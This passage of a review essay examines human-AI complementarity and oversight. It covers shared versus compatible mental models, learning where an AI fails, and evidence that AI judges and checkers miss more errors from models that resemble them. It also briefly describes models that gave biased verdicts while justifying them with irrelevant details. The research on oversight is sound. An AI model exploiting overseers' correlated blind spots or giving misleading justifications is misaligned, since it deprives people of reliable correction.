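Oktar and colleagues offer a different account of why people stop trusting advisers. They imagine a loan officer who gets recommendations from an unfamiliar adviser. If the recommendations become less favourable as credit scores rise, the officer will suspect that the adviser understands credit differently, and will discount the advice. The researchers think this could help explain why people lose confidence in algorithms after unexpected, atypical mistakes. If they are right, people lose the most trust when a contradiction seems to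 make no sense, and an AI that shared their concepts might be able to contradict them more often without being ignored. If so, human-like representations could reduce the trade-off. An experiment could test this by having two AI systems contradict people equally often, one making mistakes people find understandable and the other making mistakes they find bizarre.

### Confident mistakes

Training an AI to agree with people where they are confident is risky because confident people are sometimes wrong. Suppose a doctor is confident about 600 of 1,000 cases and right on 90% of those. An AI trained to reproduce the doctor's confident answers will learn to repeat many of the 60 mistakes.

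In the model of Hasan Amin and colleagues, an AI that agrees with confident people doesn't weaken the team, because confident people never take its advice. Real people sometimes do, although those in the datasets of Berger and colleagues usually rejected correct advice that contradicted them. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 60 patients, an AI diagnoses half of them correctly, and the doctor accepts its correct advice a third of the time. Ten patients would then get a correct diagnosis that they would not have received if the AI had agreed with the doctor.

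The same AI would also talk the doctor out of some correct answers. There are 540 of those at stake, so an AI that is often wrong on these cases could easily do more harm than good. Whether it should speak up depends on its accuracy when the doctor feels sure, which a designer can measure.

Agreement also does harm if the doctor takes it for independent confirmation, as the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues seem to have done with their AI's probabilities. Because the AI has learned to repeat the doctor's 60 mistakes, its agreement would make the doctor more certain of all of them.

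Finding out how the AI represents the task also becomes harder. Oktar and colleagues see this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. The training favours answers close to the raters' own judgements, so it reduces divergence from those judgements but may leave misalignment in place. They cite a 2023 experiment on language models that would explicitly denounce racism if asked. The models read ambiguous crime stories and had to name the guilty character. When the experimenters swapped the characters' race and gender, the models consistently picked whoever fitted the stereotype, then justified the choice with irrelevant details from the story.

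To discover such differences, people need cases where the two representations give different answers. The phases of Venus, unlike eclipse dates, could help settle the dispute between Galileo and the Pope because the two models of the heavens predicted different phases. An AI trained to agree with people will tend to give the expected answer in any such case that its trainers have thought of.

### Emulating people or augmenting them

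Psychologists and computer scientists are also debating "cognitive AI", which models how people perceive, learn and decide. Its best-known advocate, Cleotilde Gonzalez of Carnegie Mellon University, proposed with Heidari that systems that emulate human cognitive processes are essential for complementarity in dynamic decision-making, where conditions change as people act.

*Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation* raises two objections to that proposal. The first is that cognitive AI is hardly a separate category any more, because ordinary models trained on data about human behaviour already pick up human-like patterns. The second is that an AI that mirrors human cognition will also mirror its limitations, whereas a complementary AI should compensate for any noise and bias in people's judgements. The reply recommends giving each member suitable roles, communicating uncertainty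 openly, letting the person and the AI model the features of each other that matter for the work, and judging the result by how well the team performs, whatever cognitive theory the design follows.

The second objection is decisive against an AI that gives advice by imitating the person it advises. In Bittel (2026), *The Next Generation of AI Won't Replace Humans*, Gonzalez reports that cognitive models at first predict a person's choices little better than chance, but in some controlled tasks reach up to 95% accuracy after a few dozen decisions. At that accuracy, a model that offered its predictions as advice would tell people what they were about to do anyway 19 times out of 20.

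But Gonzalez says the purpose is to augment people's decisions, and a prediction of what someone will decide can help do that without being the advice. Suppose a system predicts that a doctor will dismiss a certain spot, and a separate model, trained on confirmed diagnoses, rates the spot as dangerous. The system can then show a warning for that spot and none for the spots the doctor would have caught. It represents the doctor, including the doctor's biases, separately from the disease. Emulation makes the representation of the doctor more accurate and needn't affect the representation of the disease, so the AI's errors can remain as different from the doctor's as before.

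Advocates of cognitive AI want more sharing than this. *Toward Complementary Intelligence* (2026), by Gonzalez and Malloy, describes four ways to combine cognitive AI with "machine AI", which learns from large amounts of data. The four are to align human and machine representations, have machine AI translate people's goals into a form that cognitive AI can use, have cognitive AI supply human-like data for training machine AI, and let the two adapt to each other over time. The objection applies most to training on human-like data, because data that faithfully imitate people will contain their mistakes. Whether the final system learns those mistakes depends on whether it also learns from correct answers.

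By July 2026, Gonzalez had also co-authored a paper criticising emulation, *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*. Drawing on a workshop of 70 researchers, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should stop training AI mainly to imitate people or satisfy their immediate preferences, and should pursue "interactive and complementary" alignment instead. Their criticism concerns imitating people's outputs, so it is compatible with using a model of human cognition to anticipate what people will do.

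They also apply the usual definition of complementarity to each step of a collaboration, given everything that has happened so far:

value(both, history) > max{ value(person alone, history), value(AI alone, history) }.

Developers would then train the AI to maximise total value over the collaboration. For example, a programmer may be annoyed when a coding assistant stops to ask a question or admits it is unsure. A system trained on immediate preferences would learn to avoid both, although either might improve the code and keep the programmer from relying too much on the assistant.

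The same reasoning applies to an AI that contradicts a confident doctor. In the model of Hasan Amin and colleagues, a contradiction can only lower trust, even if the AI turns out to be right. Over a longer collaboration, the doctor may learn from a biopsy that the AI was right and trust it more because it had disagreed. Chen and colleagues don't provide a method for estimating such delayed effects, and the workshop's participants named the lack of a theory of human-AI interaction as the most common obstacle.

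## Must people and AI hold the same model of the task, or only compatible ones?

Premise 4, that oversight needs shared representations, conflicts with complementarity only if "shared" means identical. The Delft design proposal for meaningful human control requires only that people and AI have compatible representations of the task.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that the people and the AI in a system each need some representation of the task, the division of roles, the desired outcome, the surroundings, and one another's abilities and limits. Both must also represent the human reasons that bear on the work, and update that representation when the reasons change. The designer decides how much detail is enough. An automated car might need to represent only a pedestrian's position and direction of movement, or also their height, age and intentions.

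In one example of incompatible representations, a driver believes that the car is in control while the car's software assigns control to the driver, so nobody is steering. Both may represent the road very well, but they disagree about who is in control, which a dashboard light could show. Compatible representations therefore have some identical content, but only where one party's actions depend on the other's.

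The other example is a hiring system that scores recorded interviews using candidates' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. It learned from interviews with current employees and their annual performance reviews, and nobody gets an explanation of the scores. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that the employer, the candidates and the AI must all attach the same meaning to "competence", which is difficult because people dispute what teamwork and creativity are. This is a much stronger requirement than the one in the driving example. If the software gives high marks for creativity to people who talk like current employees, adding an indicator like the car's dashboard light will not fix the problem.

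### What human teams share

The idea that teammates need shared mental models comes from research on human teams. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) traces it to 1990, when the psychologists Cannon-Bowers and Salas observed that expert teams could coordinate without talking. The usual explanation is that members who understand the task and each other in similar ways can predict what the others will do and need.

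A decade later, researchers were still asking what teams had to share and what "shared" meant. Sharing knowledge can mean that everyone knows the same things, as when people share a language, or that each person knows a different part, as when people share a cake. In the second arrangement, which psychologists call transactive memory, each member knows some things and also knows who knows the rest. In a design team, for example, one person may be the expert on user interfaces and another on hardware. Their colleagues don't need to understand hardware, as long as they know whom to ask.

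Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues combined 128 studies of 4,943 teams to find out which kind of sharing is associated with better teamwork. The table gives average correlations, corrected for measurement error.

| | Similar knowledge | Complementary knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| How well members worked together | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| How well the team performed | 0.39 | 0.29 |

An earlier analysis of 65 studies had found complementary knowledge ahead on both measures, so the newer studies reversed the result for performance. This reversal may not support a strong reading of premise 4, because the "similar" column also includes studies of accuracy, which compared members' mental models with an expert's. Team members who all understand the job correctly will have similar models, so some of the 0.39 correlation may come from accuracy rather than similarity. The 0.44 is an average of very different results,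 with 80% of the underlying correlations estimated to lie between 0.02 and 0.86. Since these are correlations, success may also have helped team members understand each other.

Individual studies don't settle the question. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, Lim and Klein (2006) found that similarity and accuracy both predicted performance, but they noted that earlier studies of accuracy had produced conflicting results.

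The kind of work probably explains part of the disagreement. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) argue that members of medical and military teams need similar knowledge because they depend heavily on each other and have little time, so they must anticipate one another. According to *Shared mental models and task decomposition* (2022), members don't all need similar models when a task divides into separate parts, and needless overlap can overload them with information. Mohammed, Ferzandi and Hamilton (2010), in *Metaphor no more*, likewise concluded that some roles require members' knowledge to converge while others work better with complementary models. Like members of a medical or military team, a driver who has two seconds to take over from a car must anticipate what it will do, while a radiologist who reviews the software's marks after reading the scan has less need to.

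Knowing who knows what may not always be enough. One line of research, on teams ranging from avionics troubleshooters to undergraduates, found that members often became less specialised over time and learned more about each other's jobs, and that this was associated with better performance. Human teammates also start with much in common, such as a language and a sense of what matters in an emergency. They may need to add little to this shared understanding, while a person and an AI may have to build it from nothing.

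### From human teams to human-AI teams

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) reviews research that applies these ideas to AI. Most of the researchers it cites would measure a mental model by the expectations it produces and ignore its internal form, because the expectations are what help a team. A definition from 2010 makes this precise and treats sharing as compatibility: two members share a model to the extent that they give the same answers to questions about the task and the team.

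Sometimes people only need to agree. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass on the left or the right, provided they expect the same thing. But designers fix much of an AI's behaviour in advance, and Andrews and colleagues point out that there is a correct expectation for this behaviour, which the person has to learn. A driver who expects the car to brake for cyclists is wrong if it won't. An overseer therefore needs an accurate model of the AI, which is more demanding than agreeing on a convention, but the overseer doesn't need to represent cyclists the way the car does.

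In 2022, Andrews and colleagues found no study that had measured a link between any version of a shared human-AI mental model and team performance, and none that had measured the models of both the person and the AI. One experiment that reported a benefit had tested sharing only between robots, and another had relied on people's own ratings of how well they and the AI understood each other. With little direct evidence, the case for premise 4 had until then rested mostly on research about human teams.

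In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) have since tried to connect two different representations. In their navigation task, an AI must cross a grid of 64 squares but sees only the nine around it, while a partner who sees the whole map guides it with short messages. A learned mapping translates the partner's encoding of the situation into the AI's. The AI reached its goal in 85.5% of attempts when both sides adapted to each other, and in 70.3% when only the AI adapted.

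This shows that two systems with different views can learn to cooperate, but it is weak evidence about people because the partner was a program that simulated a human. The comparison also removed the mapping, the learned message code and an artificial instructor together, so the mapping may not explain the difference in results. Training rewarded the two systems for making their encodings more alike, so they ended up less different than they started.

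### What the interface has to carry

When a person and an AI represent the task differently, the interface must give each what it needs from the other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for designing robots that work with people, lists three requirements. People must be able to see what the system is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability), and redirect it (directability). *How to make automated systems team players* lists observability and directability as features that designers must include from the start.

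Lung-scan software would be observable if it showed which parts of a scan it had analysed, so that a radiologist could tell a region where it found nothing from one it had not examined. It would be predictable if it always ignored solid nodules below a fixed size. It would be directable if the radiologist could make it search a region again with a lower threshold.

Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who relies on a guide dog to navigate, which creates a new need to control where the dog goes. The pair can reach a pharmacy without the dog knowing what one is or the person knowing how the dog recognises a kerb. Johnson and colleagues also describe a train, in which the engine provides power and the car provides cargo space. The two can be built quite differently as long as the coupling between them fits and can bear the load. Likewise, an interface can fit badly, as when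 a driver misunderstands a warning, or carry too little information, as a single probability may when a decision depends on what the AI has noticed.

The timing of information also matters. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues observe that a driver can't act if the car alerts them at the last second, and that a driver who has stopped following the traffic can't exercise the final say. They adopt a rule that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Even perfectly compatible representations don't satisfy this rule if the person has no time to use them.

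The debate about autonomous weapons has produced similar requirements. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) reports a consensus that such weapons must be predictable, reliable and transparent, that users must have accurate information about them, and that people must be able to intervene in time, but adds that there is still no settled way to put this into practice. The list doesn't require the operator and the weapon to classify targets by the same features.

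### Learning where an AI fails

An overseer most needs to predict when the AI will be wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn to do this, using a game that separates knowledge of an AI's limits from knowledge of the task. Online workers watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided whether each was defective, with a recommendation from an AI called Marvin. They could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if Marvin was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or they could press a button that computed the correct answer and earn nothing. Accepting pays on average only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

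The rule that made an object defective was random, so workers could learn only Marvin's error boundary, the line between the cases it got right and those it got wrong. For instance, Marvin might fail on every small circle and nothing else. Each version of the game had 25 workers, but the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless workers, so the results describe the better learners.

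Workers learned when to override Marvin. One of them lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, then lost money on small blue ones. After several more mistakes, this worker realised that colour was irrelevant and made every later decision correctly. This is the clearest evidence against the strong reading of premise 4, because the workers could catch Marvin's errors without any representation of what made an object defective, let alone Marvin's.

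But they could do so only when the errors followed a pattern they could describe. Workers scored lower when Marvin failed on two kinds of object (say, red squares and small circles) than when it failed on one, and scores generally fell as the objects gained features. Random errors hurt performance more. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects in the pattern and never outside it, workers' choices still improved with practice. When it was also wrong on 15% of the objects outside the pattern, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed near 50%. Even a worker who knew that pattern perfectly would have earned an average of only 1 cent by accepting Marvin's answer outside it, compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no errors there.

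Bansal and colleagues note that such randomness can arise when the AI uses features that the person can't see, which bears directly on premise 4. Two cases that differ for the AI may look the same to the person, so the AI's errors seem random even if they follow a strict rule. Suppose that software for reading lung scans fails on images from one type of scanner. A radiologist who knows which machine made each scan can learn this quickly, but one who doesn't will see only that the software is sometimes wrong.

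So oversight does need some shared representation of the task. The person must have categories that pick out the cases where the AI fails, or the interface must provide them, for example by printing the scanner's name beside the image. These categories are a small part of what the AI represents, and sharing them does not change the errors. The software still fails on the same scans, and the radiologist still reads them as before.

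Overseeing AI in practice is harder than overseeing Marvin. People rarely have a button that gives the right answer, and they may wait months to find out whether they were right. The AI may also change. Bansal and colleagues cite their own related work showing that an update can make an AI more accurate but the team worse, because the new version fails on cases where people had learned to trust the old one. A team can therefore lose compatibility suddenly, even if people remember everything they learned about the old version.

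Technical knowledge is no substitute for this experience. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* surveyed people after they had played an online game with an AI and found that those who won more often had better estimates of its abilities. Good players may be better at judging partners, but the paper also concludes that understanding the underlying technology is not enough and that people have to analyse how the system behaves.

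Telling people about an AI's weaknesses in advance has mixed effects. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025), 80 people managed two AI agents while deciding where to place food and a generator in a simulated storm-struck city. Each agent suggested a location for one of the two and drew a map summarising the flooding and the no-go areas. For half of the participants, the agents processed these data in compatible ways, so their maps always matched, but both maps were wrong in six of the 12 rounds. For the other half, the agents were incompatible, and in six rounds one map was wrong while the other was right. Half of each group received an explanation of how the agents erred.

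With incompatible agents, people who had received no explanation made better decisions on average. They took longer and consulted more information, which suggests that the conflicting maps made them more cautious. Those who had received the explanation improved over the 12 rounds, worked faster and reported less effort. Narayanan and Feigh suspect that the explanation at first gave them an "illusion of understanding". The study was short and its participants were not experts, so their disadvantage might disappear with practice.

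With compatible agents, the explanation made no difference to people's scores. When both maps were wrong in the same way, nothing on the screen revealed the error, and the correct map was not available. The person in charge could therefore notice the agents' mistakes only when the agents were incompatible. Designers who want AI agents to coordinate smoothly may be removing the disagreements that an overseer relies on. Evidence on this is still sparse. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) noted that little research had compared different patterns of AI error.

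### Cases that nobody foresaw

All of this evidence comes from situations that someone thought to test. The most serious problem with settling for compatible representations is that two of them can produce the same expectations in every tested case and then diverge in a new one. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can measure only what they think to ask, which makes unconventional behaviour hard or impossible to capture. The problem is worse when the software passes on only a score, because the user can't see that the score rests on something irrelevant until it causes an error.

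In the hiring example, suppose the employer tests the software on 100 past candidates and agrees with every score. If the two disagree about 1% of candidates, a test of this size will still find no disagreement 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). A larger test helps only if it includes candidates they disagree about. The software learned from current employees, while the employer hopes to make the company more diverse, so they are most likely to disagree about candidates unlike the current staff. Past records contain the fewest of these candidates.

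An advocate of compatible representations can reply that nobody could verify identical ones either, because tests of representational alignment also depend on which objects the researchers choose. Even if a person and an AI encoded everything identically, they would agree in the unforeseen case but could both be wrong. Sharing the AI's error would not help an overseer catch it.

The more practical part of the reply is to add safeguards besides testing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to define the situations in which a system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and to keep it within them. A car that meets conditions outside this domain could switch to a safe state or call on the driver. People also need to be able to redirect the system when it does something unexpected, and they are more likely to notice in time if the interface shows evidence as well as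 answers. These safeguards can still fail, since a system may not detect that it has left its domain.

The reply works for tasks where a person can notice an odd result, has time to act on it and can find out the right answer. Lung screening mostly qualifies, because a radiologist can inspect a strange mark, and a later scan or a biopsy can show who was right. But if the software doesn't mark a lesion, there is nothing odd to notice, so the radiologist still has to search the scan. Driving qualifies only where the car can warn the driver early enough to act. Hiring mostly fails these conditions, because the employer never sees how rejected candidates would have performed, and the software could turn away good people for years without anyone noticing.

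Compatible representations may not be enough when a task involves moral terms. The employer and the software might agree about every candidate while the software relies on an accent that happens to go with good performance reviews. Their expectations would be compatible, but the software would fail to respond to the right reasons, which tracking requires. Giving the software the same representation as a person wouldn't solve this either, because the employer may be prejudiced, and the employer and the candidates may disagree about what competence is. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral limits of a system will stay blurred because people disagree and moral considerations are hard to quantify. They conclude that people must decide when a system may depart from those limits, and whether to use it at all.

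Oversight of such tasks requires more than matching expectations, because the people involved must be able to see what a score is based on, dispute it and have it changed. Much of what they need to share with the AI is the goal, meaning what would count as a competent employee. The employer and the software can agree on that while using different evidence to predict it. The employer might use references, for example, and the software samples of past work. But some evidence, like the accent, is an unacceptable reason to reject someone even if it predicts well, so the AI can't be free to use it. Ruling out that evidence can reduce the team's complementarity if it also allowed the AI to be right where the employer was wrong.

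## Does an overseer that resembles the AI miss more of its errors?

An overseer who knows an AI's limits can still miss an error by making the same one. This is hard to study in people, because nobody can adjust how closely a person's errors resemble an AI's. But developers also use language models as overseers, to mark other models' answers and label their training data. AI overseers are easier to study, because researchers can run hundreds of pairs of models on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used such pairs in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to test whether a model is worse at overseeing models that resemble it.

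### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. Error consistency, which Xu and colleagues used to compare people with networks, corrects for this. But it counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers, and it ignores how confident they are. Goel and colleagues devised a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to deal with both problems:

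CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the observed agreement, imagine that each model picks an answer at random, using the probabilities it assigns to the options. Observed agreement is how often the two picks would match. Chance agreement is how often they would match if the models were just as accurate but otherwise unrelated. For questions with k options,

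chance agreement = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) / (k − 1),

where c₁ and c₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and a value near 1 means that they make nearly all the same mistakes.

The paper's example has two questions with options A and B, where A is correct on the first and B on the second. One model gives A a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Their picks would match 66% of the time on the first question (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) and 56% on the second, so the observed agreement averages 0.61. Both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.55, which makes the chance agreement 0.505 and CAPA 0.21. Error consistency would be 1, because both models are right on the first question and wrong on the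 second.

CAPA also accounts for whether two models give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions with complete confidence. Each gets 80 right, and there are ten that both get wrong. Error consistency is 0.375 whichever wrong options they choose on those ten, but CAPA is 0.42 if they always choose the same one and 0.13 if they never do. This difference matters for oversight because an overseer that reaches the same wrong answer as the AI will approve it, while one that reaches a different wrong answer will still disagree, which may lead someone to look again.

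### Judges give similar models higher marks

To test AI judges, Goel and colleagues took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering 14 subjects. Thirty-nine models answered each question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in their own words. The researchers calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judge models then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

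All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because the more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). Some public rankings keep a judge from marking its own answers, but that doesn't remove the bias toward similar models.

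A judge can give higher marks by accepting more wrong answers or by rejecting fewer right ones, and only the first means missing more errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. Models solved problems from nine benchmarks, and models then checked the solutions. Across 132 pairs of different models, the checker accepted more wrong answers when the two models' written solutions were more similar.

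They express a checker's usefulness as

gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right.

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, and a checker accepts 54 of the right solutions and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the accepted solutions, 82% are right, up 22 percentage points from the model's 60%. If the checker resembled the model more and accepted 24 wrong solutions, the gain would be only nine points.

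Checking helped least when models checked their own work and most when they checked work from other model families. Stronger models were less useful at checking their own work but more useful at checking other families' work. One reason may be that newer models already look for mistakes while writing their solutions. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

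Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed Sudoku, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as supplying it, so an overseer who shares the AI's misconception lacks the knowledge to catch the error.

However, models from different families don't always make different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that adding an auditor from another family did not reduce shared errors. The similarity of the errors themselves did matter. Of six arrangements that could replace a single judge, the one whose errors were least like the judge's (an error consistency of 0.34) gained 10 points, and the one whose errors were most like the judge's (0.65) gained three. Six arrangements are too few to establish a rule, but the result agrees with the larger studies.

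### When a weaker model trains a stronger one

An overseer can also correct an AI by labelling training examples. In weak-to-strong training, a large student model learns from a smaller teacher model's labels and often becomes more accurate than the teacher. The usual explanation is elicitation, in which the labels draw out knowledge the student already had. Goel and colleagues suspected that the student also gains knowledge that only the teacher had.

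One study paired four teacher models with three student models about three to nine times their size and trained each pair on 15 language tasks. The teachers had already been trained on the tasks, so they started out more accurate than the students.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
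| Estimated ceiling if the student also used all the teacher's knowledge | 89.2% |

Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teacher (the correlation between CAPA similarity and gain was −0.85). Differences in accuracy explained much of this correlation, which shrank to −0.35 once the researchers accounted for them.

Goel and colleagues also looked at the test questions that the teacher got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong. Students trained on the teacher's labels answered 42% of these correctly, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed on by the teacher. Some of it could be luck, because two training runs seldom fail on exactly the same questions. Elicitation was clearly important as well, because students trained on the teacher's labels answered 72% of the questions correctly where the teacher was wrong and the student trained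 on correct labels was right.

In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically how a difference in representations could produce such gains. A model can recognise a car's make from its logo or from the design of the whole car. Suppose the teacher relies on the design and has learned from a small set of photographs, some with wrong labels. Its mistakes will depend on the design. For a student that relies on the logo, those mistakes act as random noise and average out over many photographs.

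Let w be the number of features the teacher uses, s the number the student uses and o the number they share. The teacher learns from n labelled examples and then labels N new ones for the student. The error that comes from noise in the original labels is proportional to w/n for the teacher and, for the student, to

o/n + (s/N) × (w − o)/n.

The student reproduces the teacher's noise in the features they share and averages away most of the rest. With w = 20, s = 10, n = 100 and N = 1,000, the teacher's figure is 0.20. The student's is 0.10 if it shares all ten of its features with the teacher, and 0.02 if it shares only two.

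This is direct theoretical support for premise 3, at least when one model trains another, because the shared features transmit the errors. The result assumes that both sets of features are good enough for the task. The gain can also have other causes. Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, in simple models, a student can also outperform its teacher because the student's training better prevents it from fitting noise.

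### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues also found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both benchmarks they used, the more accurate models had higher CAPA values. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

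*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

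Overlapping training data may be part of the reason. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on datasets that overlapped to different degrees, and more overlap generally led to more similar internal representations. They did not test whether the models' errors also became more similar. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of different models was unanimously and genuinely wrong on four of 198 science problems, each time because of a shared convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting an enthalpy per mole.

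Recent models share many errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. They convert the average error correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would provide as much statistical information as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
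|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The large and small models had almost unrelated errors (0.07), so combining them gave the most independent evidence. But the three most accurate judges still had the best majority vote. Independence doesn't help without accuracy, since a coin toss also makes errors unrelated to the AI's. On a second dataset, where the large models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, the panel that mixed the two did best.

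The trend has exceptions. On that second dataset, the Gemini models' errors were hardly more correlated than those of the small models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten leading models on 62 questions and found that the two best, Claude and Gemini, had nearly unrelated error patterns (a correlation of 0.12). But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts of 568 events, the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.74. Testing two models on one task may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they will fail together on another.

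Faulty answer keys could also exaggerate the trend. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, 42% to 48% of the apparent errors of the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled. Suppose that 2% of a test's answers are wrong and that two models are marked wrong on all of those questions. If each model also gets 20% of the other questions wrong, independently of the other model, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.07. If each gets only 2% of the others wrong, the correlation will be about 0.5. The better models would look far more alike even though they shared no misconceptions. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the answer key barely changed their result, but they report this for the small models, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

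### What this means for people

These studies support choosing an overseer, human or AI, whose errors are as independent of the AI's as possible without being much more frequent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, compared with 0.77 between its three AI models. But people don't automatically meet this standard, because their errors can also be correlated with an AI's, as Byun and Wilder found in forecasting.

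None of this shows that an overseer should avoid understanding the AI, because CAPA compares answers, and two models can give the same answers using different representations. Sun-centred and Earth-centred astronomers, for example, predicted the same eclipses. Goel and colleagues compared outputs partly because developers keep the inner workings of many models private. They also cite an argument that systems with similar mechanisms make similar mistakes, which would make shared mistakes an indirect sign of shared mechanisms.

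How well models' outputs predict their shared failures depends on how the outputs are compared. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts and used them to try to predict which pairs would fail together on ten other tests. Similarity of meaning was almost no help. Shared failures, corrected for chance, averaged 0.141 for the pairs most similar in meaning and 0.139 for the least similar. A measure of shared patterns in the text, based on how well a file-compression program could compress two models' answers together, was a better predictor. By that measure, shared failures averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar.

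Goel and colleagues also did not give their judges a mental model of the systems they were judging. The judges saw a question and an answer, but no record of where the system tended to fail. The experiment therefore varied how much the overseer resembled the AI, but not how much it knew about the AI. An overseer can learn about an AI without becoming more like it, as the assembly-line workers did when they learned when to override Marvin without learning how to recognise a defect.

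The link between resemblance and missed errors is so far only a correlation. Goel and colleagues point out that proving resemblance is the cause would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. With people, researchers could teach two groups the same facts about an AI's weaknesses, train only one group to classify cases by the AI's features, and compare which errors each group catches. If the group trained on the AI's features missed more errors despite being equally accurate, the shared representation would be the cause, since both groups would know the same things about the AI.

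## Have combined human and AI overseers kept their complementary strengths?

People are promising overseers of AI because an AI's errors often resemble another AI's more than a person's. This difference helps only if it remains when people and an AI check work together. Three linked studies, published between October 2025 and October 2026, tested this on tasks such as checking facts and spotting deception. Rishub Jain, who began this work at Google DeepMind, was a lead author of all three. Each study compared people alone, an AI alone and people assisted by an AI. The researchers also tried using human answers for some cases and AI answers for others.

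### Checking facts with and without the AI's verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written in reply to real users. Trained fact-checkers supplied the right answers. The AI was a version of Gemini that the researchers had taught to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

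The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The raters, 475 people recruited online, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. The researchers then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%, so combining them raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is complementarity in the strict sense, because the combination beat both the AI and the raters alone. However, the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which probably overstates the gain a little.

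Next they tested whether the AI could also help the raters with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each of the ten conditions. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the ten groups. The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.

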